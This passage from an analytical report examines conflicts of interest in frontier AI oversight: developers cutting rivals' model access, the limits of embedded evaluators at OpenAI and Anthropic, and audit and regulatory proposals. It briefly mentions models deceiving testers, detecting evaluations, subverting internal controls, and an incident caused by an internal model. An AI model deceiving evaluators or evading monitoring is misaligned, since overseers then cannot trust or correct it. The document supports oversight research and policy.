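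Caution and self-interest can both lead a developer to withhold a model, so the decision alone doesn't reveal the motive. How the developer treats the model internally is better evidence. If it withholds the model because the model is hard to control, it should also restrict and monitor its own staff's use. That explanation is hard to believe if hundreds of employees use the model freely for ordinary work. Mythos Preview is a less clear case because Anthropic's stated fear was that outsiders would use it to attack software, and a company can trust its employees more than it trusts outsiders without being inconsistent.

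### Three competitors who lost access

AI developers sell model access to companies whose products compete with theirs. Coding tools are the main example. Windsurf and Cursor let programmers use models from several developers, while Anthropic and OpenAI sell their own coding tools, Claude Code and Codex.

In June 2025, Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to its Claude 3 models. Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, complained of getting less than five days' notice and said he was concerned that such conduct would harm others in the industry, according to DevX's *Anthropic cuts Windsurf's access to Claude*. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic confirmed that the main reason was news reports that OpenAI was buying Windsurf. He said it would be "odd" to sell Claude to OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025).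 He also said that Anthropic was short of computing power.

The shortage was probably real, but Anthropic still had to choose whom to leave out. The American Bazaar reported that Cursor, GitHub Copilot and Cognition's Devin seemed to have direct access to the newer Claude 4 models from launch day, while Windsurf did not. Van Klinken (2025) pointed out in *Windsurf, acquired by OpenAI, gets the cold shoulder from Anthropic* that, as far as was publicly known, Windsurf was still independent when it lost access. It lost access because of a planned sale to OpenAI. That sale later fell through, and Google and Cognition divided the company between them, according to *Powers Realign in AI-Assisted Coding*.

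Two months later, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's own access to Claude. An Anthropic spokesperson said that OpenAI's technical staff had used Claude's coding tools before the launch of GPT-5, in "a direct violation of our terms of service". The terms forbid customers from using Claude to build a competing product or train competing models. According to Crouse's *Claude API Controversy* (2025), OpenAI said it had used Claude for standard benchmarking and safety work. Briefly's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access to Claude* reports that OpenAI spokesperson Hannah Wong called the decision disappointing because Anthropic could still use OpenAI's models.

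In August 2026, OpenAI similarly gave notice that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor. It proposed November 12 as the final day and withheld its future models. SpaceX, Elon Musk's company, had just bought Cursor's maker for $60 billion. SpaceX also owns xAI, whose Grok models compete with OpenAI's. OpenAI's stated reason, in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), was that it could not be confident SpaceX would follow OpenAI's terms. It said that Twitter, which Musk bought in 2022, had broken a contract with OpenAI, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service. Cursor had also been offering a rival's model, Grok 4.5, on every plan since July, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026).

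| | Windsurf, 2025 | OpenAI, 2025 | Cursor, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who cut off access | Anthropic | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Main stated reason | Reported sale to OpenAI | Breach of terms | Distrust of the new owner |
| Alleged rule-breaker | Nobody | The customer | The new owner's other companies |

Only the middle case is rule enforcement in the ordinary sense. Anthropic openly treated Windsurf as part of a competitor, and OpenAI acted against Cursor because of what it expected the new owner to do. A company's bad record is a legitimate reason to end a contract with it, and OpenAI's contract gave it a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership. But OpenAI would have had a commercial reason to cancel even if Musk's companies had kept every promise.

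### Telling enforcement from exclusion

The best evidence in the dispute between Anthropic and OpenAI would be the record of what OpenAI's staff asked Claude to do. If they gave it a fixed set of test questions and compared its scores with their own models' scores, they were benchmarking, as OpenAI said. If they had it write software for GPT-5 or trained GPT-5 on its answers, they were building a competing product. Both companies should have relevant records, and an outsider who saw them could probably settle the question without publishing trade secrets.

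Knowing when Anthropic discovered the coding use would also help establish its motive, because it acted shortly before the launch of GPT-5. The date may have been a coincidence if Anthropic had found out only days earlier, but the launch looks like the real reason if it had known for months and waited. *Anthropic cuts off OpenAI's access to its Claude models* (Ha, 2025) reports that Anthropic promised to let OpenAI continue benchmarking. That promise supports Anthropic's account, since a company that mainly wanted to hurt a rival would have had less reason to leave the permitted use in place.

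Penalties for building competing products are harder to compare than penalties for fraud or spam. The SEC could show that the NASD treated market makers more gently than day traders, because both groups had broken rules. Only competitors can break a rule against building competing products, so penalties under that rule can't show whether a developer treats competitors worse than other customers. It would be better to compare how the developer treats competitors it needs with how it treats competitors it doesn't need.

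Anthropic cut off Windsurf over a reported sale, but it kept supplying Cursor after SpaceX, a rival developer, had bought it. IDC (2026), a market research company, suggests that Anthropic may value its wider relationship with SpaceX, which includes access to computing power. That is a guess about motives, and Anthropic may have had more capacity to sell in 2026 than in 2025. Still, the difference is easier to explain as a business decision than as Anthropic following a rule.

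A developer that bans the use of its model to build a rival would have a conflict of interest even if it enforced the ban with perfect consistency. Unlike a ban on fraud, which protects the public, this ban protects the developer's sales. Most businesses would hesitate to help a competitor copy their product, so the ban is understandable, but a developer should not present it as a safety measure.

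### Why the remedies differ

When Pipeline's affiliate bought shares ahead of a pension fund, the fund paid a higher price. Internal use of an AI model takes nothing directly from customers. Its main drawback is risk, much of which falls on outsiders such as Hugging Face. OpenAI said that the July incident did not affect its customers' data or its products. Pipeline's customers could make it drop its affiliate by threatening to trade elsewhere, but people who have never bought anything from OpenAI can't threaten to take their business away.

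The rule that an operator should give its affiliate no privilege it would refuse an unrelated firm also works badly here. A developer could comply by selling its helpful-only models to everyone, which would be much more dangerous than the unequal treatment. It could also comply by no longer using such models itself, but then it would not find out what its products can do.

Each exemption is better judged by whether its purpose requires it. A hacking test requires a model that doesn't refuse, but that model can still be monitored. A model with fewer safeguards should have stronger barriers around it. Someone who doesn't benefit from faster research should approve the exemption. The main safety tests should come before wide internal use, since the company may run the model for months before releasing it.

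Outsiders would still have to check that the developer followed these rules. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, proposes that a third party examine the sensitive material and publish only its conclusion. Charnock and colleagues describe one such check, in which David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses.

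Remedies for unfair access can follow the stock exchanges more closely, because the injured customer knows that something has happened. A developer could promise a minimum notice period, a written reason and an appeal to someone outside the company. Windsurf, unlike a firm punished by the NYSE, had no regulator to appeal to. According to The Next Web, European law does not fill this gap, because its rules on switching between cloud services protect customers who leave a provider but not those a provider drops. A duty to supply every competitor would go too far, since developers have limited computing power and some customers do break the rules. But five days' notice leaves a company little time to rebuild a product around another model.

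## Can evaluators be independent if the developer chooses them?

Someone outside the company has to check how a developer treats its own models, but at present the developer usually decides who that is and what they may see. An evaluator chosen this way can still be critical, as METR was about Anthropic's August risk report. But the developer could have invited somebody milder, and the public rarely learns which evaluators it passed over. "Independent" becomes easier to judge when broken into five questions:

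1. Who selects the evaluator?
2. Who pays for the work?
3. Who decides what the evaluator may see?
4. Who controls what it publishes?
5. Who can end the arrangement?

The same arrangement can do well on some of these and badly on others. The NYSE paid the law firm that audited its policing after 2005, for example, but the SEC could reject its choice of firm. FINRA controlled its own staff when it policed the NYSE, but the exchange could drop FINRA.

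### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on selecting and paying evaluators comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Many plants there had to choose and pay a private auditor to measure their pollution and report the readings to the state regulator. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test another system in a two-year study of 473 plants, and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

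About half of the plants stayed under the old rules. For the rest, the experiment changed several things:

- Each plant got an auditor by random assignment.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Other technicians measured a random sample of the plants again, which the researchers called a back-check.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the soot and dust in chimney smoke. The back-checks showed that 59% actually did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, much as Huang and colleagues found many company profits just above zero. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a plant that was over the limit. The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, enough to move a plant from the middle of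 the range to cleaner than about 58% of plants.

The experiment can't show which change produced these results, because it introduced most of the changes together. Reiffen and Robe's condition for an honest broker, which weighs the inspection rate and the penalty against the gain from cheating, helps explain why the effects are hard to separate, since the changes affected all three. Random assignment and central payment reduced the gain, because a plant could no longer reward a friendly auditor with next year's contract. Back-checks raised the chance of getting caught, and the accuracy bonus raised the penalty.

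Suppose an auditor can secure a contract worth $500 by writing a friendly report, but loses $2,000 if caught lying. Checking 25% of reports would keep him honest. If the plant has no say in his next contract and can offer only a $100 bribe, checking 5% is enough. Either frequent checks without random assignment or random assignment with very few checks might therefore have worked.

AI evaluation also lacks some of the conditions that helped in Gujarat. Pollution limits there were fixed numbers, a second technician could repeat a measurement, and the reports went to a regulator that could punish the plant. Plants probably cut their pollution because they expected the regulator to see accurate readings. An honest report on an AI model may not reach anyone with the power to act on it.

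### Choosing among honest evaluators

A developer's choice of evaluator can distort the result even if every evaluator is honest. Testing methods for AI are new, and competent teams will get different answers. Suppose ten teams could measure how well a model performs a dangerous task. The model's true score is 50, and the teams' results follow a bell curve centered on 50 with a standard deviation of 10. A team chosen at random will report 50 on average. If the developer could guess which team would report the lowest score and chose that one, the reported score would average about 35.

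If the developer's framework requires extra safeguards at a score of 40, a randomly selected team would clear the model about 16% of the time, and the team the developer picks would clear it about 82% of the time. No developer can predict results this well, but evaluators publish their work, so a developer can learn which ones tend to use harder tests or look longer for hidden abilities.

Assigning evaluators at random would remove the advantage a developer gains by choosing its own. This requires a pool of qualified evaluators and someone other than the developer to assign them. Frontier AI has few qualified evaluators, and in most places nobody independent of the developer assigns them.

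### The first evaluators inside

Most outside evaluators have tested models remotely, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, and many depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. Models may also detect that they are being tested.

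The proposed answer is an *embedded assessment*, in which outside evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) counts METR's three-week test of Anthropic's internal monitoring in March 2026 as the first. The sole evaluator found several new weaknesses, which was a good result for one person, but a pilot that small could not establish whether the rest of the system was sound.

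The second assessment, METR and Redwood Research's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, lasted six days at OpenAI's offices. The investigators could not question the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. In both assessments, the developer could decide whether to give outsiders access, and the evaluators had little time to follow up on what they found.

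In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said his company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. OpenAI's Sam Altman then promised independent evaluators "employee-like access", and Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support. In October, Abdullahi (2026) reported on Anthropic's arrangement in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, while METR was at the company measuring how much its research was accelerating.

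### OpenAI's four evaluators

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November 2026. Three are research groups known for testing models, and the fourth, Goodfire, is a company that studies how models work internally.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Announced scale |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether its safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months |
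| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and later its monitoring | Two assessments, the second agreed only provisionally |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Embedded researchers using Goodfire's own software |

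METR's terms are better than those of its August investigation. According to the announcement quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR can question versions of the model saved during the training run and read the records of OpenAI's monitoring for misalignment. METR also sets its own priorities within that run, but the agreement limits it to that run for the first phase.

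Goodfire's role is different, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to make improvements. It will publish some of what it learns as the work goes on. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. Goodfire's work may make OpenAI's models safer, but it does not give the public an independent assessment of them.

OpenAI has a say over individuals as well as organisations, because it must approve each member of Transluce's team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. A company has good reason to check who enters its offices, since an evaluator's staff could steal secrets or leave for a competitor. But it could use the same power to keep out a persistent investigator. This would be harder if OpenAI had to give a written reason for each rejection, which the evaluator could publish without the person's name.

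### How close is this to an employee's access?

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Its staff can use a few models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and read the models' unedited reasoning. They can also examine selected tests, many transcripts from earlier runs, and documents in which OpenAI argues that a model is safe. They must ask for anything else, and OpenAI decides whether to provide it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

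Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo's staff can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

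This restriction matters because employees often know about undocumented problems. An engineer might tell evaluators that colleagues routinely ignore a certain alert, so they would know where to look. She is less likely to say so if her employer will find out that she wants to talk. OpenAI told NPR that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, that no standards yet exist for such work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

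"Employee-like" access is a vague promise because different employees have different levels of access. Charnock and colleagues suggest a more useful benchmark, the access given to employees who do similar risk assessments or to senior alignment researchers. A senior alignment researcher could presumably message a colleague without asking permission. By that standard, OpenAI's terms fall well short of what Altman promised, although they go beyond what outside evaluators normally get. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme for that reason, noting that OpenAI chose credible partners without being forced to.

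Within three weeks, Apollo and OpenAI were arguing in public about how much access the agreement gave. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access" his company had intended to give (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). He also said he was disappointed that Apollo was trying to influence the decision while talks continued.

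The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI had promised only "selected" models and training data for the first stage, and Chen's reply concerns initial access. But Apollo set out to assess four claims, including that models have not tried to subvert controls during internal use and that the company could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. Apollo can't verify either of these with evidence from one part of one model's training. Nightingale concluded in a memo that the access was insufficient to assess the claims.

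EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Apollo had already said the pilot's terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. Apollo accepted them anyway, presumably because limited access seemed better than none. An evaluator has little bargaining power if refusing means that OpenAI invites somebody else. Apollo's main leverage is publicity. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain its working conditions publicly an essential part of the agreement, and Meinke's complaint shows that this right is useful in practice.

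### Who decides what the public reads?

In September, Amodei said that developers should not edit evaluators' main conclusions before publication, and OpenAI took a similar position a few days later. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over publication because they feared for their trade secrets. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) cites two people who knew about the talks as saying that both companies wanted strict control until at least 5 October, though Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by the 8th.

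Anthropic replied that evaluators it has worked with before decide their own methods, findings and publications. It keeps the right to review and approve reports from new evaluators while they learn how its models work. New evaluators may need help to avoid making mistakes or accidentally releasing confidential information. But this policy also means that an evaluator gains independence by satisfying the company it evaluates, and that it has the most reason to be agreeable in its first reports. OpenAI said it did not want to approve whole reports, that it usually removes confidential details, and that evaluators can say when it has made large cuts.

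The November agreements follow that approach. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask for removals merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Transluce has similar rights and will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

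These terms prevent OpenAI from secretly turning a bad report into a good one, but they do not let readers check the evaluator's reasoning. It can also be hard to tell a confidential fact from an embarrassing one. If a report shows that a monitoring system misses certain attacks, publishing the details would both help attackers and embarrass OpenAI. Anthropic's cuts to METR's assessment raised the same problem. METR had also let the four developers in its *Frontier Risk Report* approve which non-public information it disclosed.

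More troubling, Transluce has agreed not to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Suppose it found that a released model deceived its testers in 2% of trials and an internal model did so in 10%. It could publish only the first figure, which would be accurate but would mislead the public. The committee would learn both figures. But outsiders know least about internal models, and such models caused the Hugging Face incident.

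Under a separate rule, Apollo cannot publish anything based on a conversation with an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer said his team had switched off a monitor for a week to speed up training, Apollo could search the records for the gap and publish what it found. If the records were inconclusive, Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation to publish the claim. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report the refusal and how it limited the conclusions, but not what the engineer had said.

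The rule reasonably protects OpenAI against rumours and honest misunderstandings, since one employee can easily be wrong about a large company. It works badly for facts known only to the people involved, such as whether a manager discouraged someone from reporting a problem. An invited evaluator cannot demand documents and testimony from OpenAI, whereas the SEC could demand them from the NYSE.

OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Security researchers often give companies this time so that criminals don't learn of a weakness before the company fixes it. A fixed deadline would prevent a company from delaying an unwelcome report indefinitely by repairing the problem slowly.

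### Money, careers and shared beliefs

Evaluators disagree about whether to take developers' money. METR is accepting no payment for its work at Anthropic, and Transluce is accepting none for its OpenAI pilot, though OpenAI covers the pilot's computing costs and supplies equipment and a workspace. Anthropic is paying Faculty, the consulting company Accenture's AI arm, whose selection as its first embedded evaluator it announced in September. Anthropic said in the same announcement that this was not how such work should be funded, according to a Next Web headline that Stan links to.

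Faculty may have a larger conflict of interest than its fee. Its parent company, Accenture, announced a partnership with Anthropic in December 2025 to help businesses use Claude, so Accenture benefits if customers trust Anthropic's models. A rule that required evaluators to disclose only their fees would not cover this partnership.

Refusing payment doesn't make an evaluator independent of the developer either, because the evaluator still needs access to the developer's models. An organisation that studies the most advanced models has little to study if every developer shuts it out, and its donors may then lose interest. In Gujarat, an auditor disliked by one plant could still audit hundreds of others. METR has only a few companies to evaluate, so it would lose a large part of its work if it fell out with one of them.

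Evaluators may also have other business or research interests. Apollo has worked with OpenAI to test methods of preventing deceptive behaviour, and it offers a monitoring tool called Watcher. That research gives Apollo useful knowledge of OpenAI's methods, but it might also make Apollo reluctant to conclude that those methods had failed. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but an evaluator has a reason to stay on good terms with a developer that might buy it.

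Critics also point out that evaluators and developers share a small social world. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI, and researchers often move between evaluators and developers. An evaluator who hopes to be hired by a developer may hesitate to offend it. OpenAI's announcement has headings on conflict disclosures and "cool off periods", which normally require people to wait before moving from one side to the other.

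Many people in this field also have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long treated AI as a possible cause of catastrophe. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, grew out of the movement and is among the largest funders of AI safety work. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. Sceptics worry that people with these ties will exaggerate catastrophic risks, neglect more ordinary harms, or be gentler with Anthropic than with its competitors.

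These worries involve different biases. An evaluator who exaggerated catastrophic risks would be harsh on every frontier developer, including Anthropic. METR criticised Anthropic's reports on automated research, which does not look like favouritism, though two reviews are too few to rule it out. Shared beliefs are more likely to affect which dangers evaluators look for than what they report about them, and disclosing payments would not reveal that influence. Using evaluators with different backgrounds would help more, but picking them at random from a like-minded pool would not help.

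### Do companies act on what outsiders find?

An evaluator can be completely independent and still have no effect. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published at Harvard in November 2026, searched for public evidence that companies had responded to outside findings. It covered reports from government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations between March 2023 and August 2026:

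| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Evaluation reports | 449 |
| Distinct findings about frontier models | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings that might indicate a safety hazard under developers' own frameworks | 211 |
| Of these, findings that met the study's criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Of these, findings with a specific and proportionate public response from the company | 25 |

The other 154 significant findings, or 86%, had no such response. A response counted only if the company publicly described a specific measure, such as a new safeguard or model change, and explicitly linked it to the finding. Governments and other policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case led to binding action.

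The public could not verify a company's response to 86% of the findings. That is discouraging, but it doesn't show how many findings companies ignored. A company might fix a weakness quietly to avoid attracting attackers, include the repair in a general update without crediting anyone, or have found the same problem earlier. The result would look the same if companies fixed every problem but credited outsiders only 14% of the time.

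Most of the reports also came from evaluators without embedded access, since embedded assessments began only in March 2026. A developer may respond better to evaluators who work in its offices and can show an engineer what went wrong, but it may also find it easier to dismiss them privately. The NYSE's internal auditors had good access and still did not get a prompt response.

### What conditions would make the assessments credible?

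Charnock and colleagues propose terms for embedded assessments, concentrating on how developers use AI internally. They want evaluators to cover monitoring of AI agents, the security controls on those agents, and the alignment of the models. OpenAI's agreements meet some of their other conditions:

| Proposed condition | Terms at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Access equal to that of employees doing similar work, with reasons for any refusal | Access is narrower, but Transluce can publish refusals |
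| Continuous assessment, with extra investigations after serious incidents | Apollo has four months and Transluce six weeks |
| Detailed public reports at least every three months | Apollo plans two reports and Transluce one |
| The company may remove only sensitive information, and the evaluator says whether the cuts matter | Largely met, except that Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |
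| Serious or unresolved concerns go to the board or another oversight body | Transluce can go to the Safety and Security Committee |
| The company publishes a plan for responding and reports on its progress | Not among the terms Transluce published |

The last condition would supply the evidence that the Belfer researchers could not find. If OpenAI had to list each recommendation, say whether it was accepted and later report what had been done, readers could tell whether the company had acted on a recommendation without announcing it or had ignored it. Stephen Casper worked on both papers, which may explain why the remedy fits the problem so well.

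Continuous assessment would also make it harder for a developer to end an arrangement by doing nothing. Transluce and OpenAI intend to carry out a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details. OpenAI can therefore wait for the first report before deciding how much access to give next time, and Transluce will write that report knowing this. Even a permanent arrangement needs a rule about cancellation. Without one, a developer can drop a planned check midway, as Anthropic did with one of METR's. A developer would gain less by cancelling if it had to explain the decision publicly and could cancel only after the evaluator had published what it already knew.

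Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms that would prevent developers from shopping for a favourable auditor, compulsory disclosure of financial relationships, and cooling-off periods for people moving between developers and auditors. They also urge the industry to explore ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Auditors would choose their own measures instead of confirming that a developer had passed tests it had designed. The developer could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions.

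They would also have each audit state how much confidence it deserves, on a four-level scale. The first level matches the best current practice, in which auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. The second, their near-term goal for the leading developers, requires more non-public information and an examination of the whole company. An auditor at the fourth level could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do that for frontier AI. These labels would discourage a developer from presenting a six-week pilot as proof that nothing is wrong. Audit findings would also expire when the facts behind them changed, which can happen within days at an AI developer.

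To keep auditors honest, Brundage and colleagues recommend a body modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit America's listed companies. The new body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation and would need government approval for its standards. It could also have a second team repeat part of an assessment and compare the results, as the back-checks in Gujarat did, although two competent teams will disagree more often about an AI model than about a chimney's emissions.

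Many of the people who wrote the proposal work for organisations that might do the auditing, including METR, Apollo and Transluce. They would gain influence, and in some cases income, if developers had to submit to audits. Their estimates of what audits can achieve therefore deserve the same scepticism as a developer's estimates of its own safety, though this conflict of interest is no reason to reject their arguments.

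Developers also object, reasonably, that evaluators will carry secrets from one company to another. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising evaluators, keeping them away from unrelated work and limiting what they can take out of the building. One idea in the talks that Reuters described goes further and would ban evaluators from working at two companies at once. This would protect secrets, but it would also make each evaluator depend on a single developer for access and give up the kind of advantage FINRA had from watching several exchanges at once. An evaluator that has worked at only one company can't easily tell whether that company's safeguards are unusually weak. Using separate teams within the same evaluator, which share conclusions but not technical details, would preserve some ability to compare companies.

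## Do new laws and industry bodies remove the conflict?

No U.S. law now in force stops AI developers from choosing their own evaluators, and most proposals wouldn't either. Some would still change a good deal by requiring outside checks or by putting a public agency in charge of the people who do them. The table compares them on the points that mattered most in the exchange reforms.

| Route | Who sets the standard | Who picks and pays the checker | Who can punish | Who supervises |
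|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord, signed in 2026 | Each developer | The developer | Nobody | The developer's own board |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Mainly each developer, in its published framework | California and New York require no audit; Illinois requires an independent one from 2028 | The state | The state |
| EU Code of Practice | The Code, though developers set their own risk limits | The developer | European Commission | The Commission's AI Office |
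| Standards Authority for Frontier AI, planned | The authority | Not announced | Not announced | No government body |
| Supervised industry body, proposed | The body, if a federal agency approves | The body, with members' fees | The body and the agency | The agency |
| FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress | The developer writes a framework and a licensed checker judges it | The developer, from licensed organisations | Attorneys general, and the Commerce Secretary in an emergency | A federal under secretary |
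| Compulsory insurance, proposed | The insurer | The developer chooses and pays the insurer | The insurer, through its price | Whoever enforces the duty to insure |

### Promises made at the White House

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The companies promised to monitor their models, set up internal controls, have outsiders assess those controls, and let an independent board committee review progress. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, but the White House announced no means of enforcing it.

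By 31 December, each company is supposed to hire an external auditor, form an internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore keep its promise on auditing by signing a contract on 31 December.

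The Accord also does not define who may do the assessments, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest, as Desai (2026) complains in *Schellman CEO*. Desai's firm sells AI assurance and would profit from stricter rules on who may provide it, but her description is accurate. An evaluator could help design a developer's controls and then assess them, or agree to a scope that leaves out the main risks. Anthropic could presumably satisfy the Accord by using Faculty as its evaluator, even though Faculty's parent company helps businesses adopt Claude.

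Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force that agreed the dates with the companies. He used to chair the SEC, so he has seen how a government supervises private regulators. He could reject an exchange's proposed rule there, but under the Accord he can't reject a developer's standards or its choice of auditor.

Trump told reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other", as Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) reported in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*. The commitments don't provide for that, since each company hires its own auditor and answers to its own board. Elon Musk had proposed something closer to mutual policing two weeks earlier, when he called for American and Chinese developers to test each other's models before release, according to Rubio-Licht. The idea is attractive because a rival has no reason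 to be lenient, and the NASD's market makers were not lenient with the day traders. But a rival does have a reason to find fault and to learn how the other company's model works.

Trump also defended self-policing by arguing that AI models are very complex and hard for outsiders to get into. Congress accepted much the same argument about stock trading in 1934, but it still gave the SEC authority over the exchanges.

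### State laws and the European code

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. The framework must describe how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, though a developer could presumably comply by writing that it uses none. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 with similar duties, a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

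The whistleblower protections may do more to address conflicts of interest than the published frameworks. An engineer who knows that her team switched off a monitor is often the only person outside management who could report it, and the evaluators now working at OpenAI cannot talk to her freely.

Illinois went further than either state with SB 315, which requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to do so. *A view from DC*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, calls the audits the law's main distinguishing feature.

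How much the audits achieve will depend on what "independent" means in practice and on what the auditors measure. A law can forbid an auditor to own shares in the developer or sell it other services, but still let the developer choose the auditor and decide whether to rehire it. Gujarat's pollution auditors were also outside firms. If auditors only compare a developer's conduct with the developer's own framework, a company with a vague framework will pass easily.

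The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. A developer that signs the safety chapter promises to have qualified independent external evaluators test its riskiest models, in addition to its own tests. It may skip the outside evaluation only if the model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it has looked for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one, for example after a public call lasting 20 business days. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

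The second exception is understandable, because qualified evaluators are scarce, but it means a developer can benefit from offering bad terms. Suppose a company allows evaluators one week, no access to unreleased models and no right to publish. The best organisations decline, the 20 days pass, and the company goes ahead with its own tests. To prevent this, somebody would have to judge whether the offer was reasonable.

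In Europe, the AI Act lets the European Commission demand information, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer that picks a lenient evaluator therefore risks having the Commission check the results, much as Gujarat's auditors risked being checked once technicians began repeating their measurements. The size of that risk depends on how many models the Commission re-examines.

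### The industry's own standards body

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body that would test frontier models before release and could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if they became too dangerous. He modeled it on FINRA, which polices brokers under government oversight, according to Constantin's *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (2026). Hassabis thought the industry would have to provide most of the money, because the body would need expensive experts and a lot of computing power. OpenAI confirmed in September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, as The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

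By the end of that month the government had dropped out of the plan. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies would go ahead without federal oversight and hoped to launch the body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. They had first wanted it to be federally supervised, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026). The authority would reportedly set standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and certify outside auditors. The companies have not said what it could do to a member that broke its rules, and it does not seem to have launched by early December.

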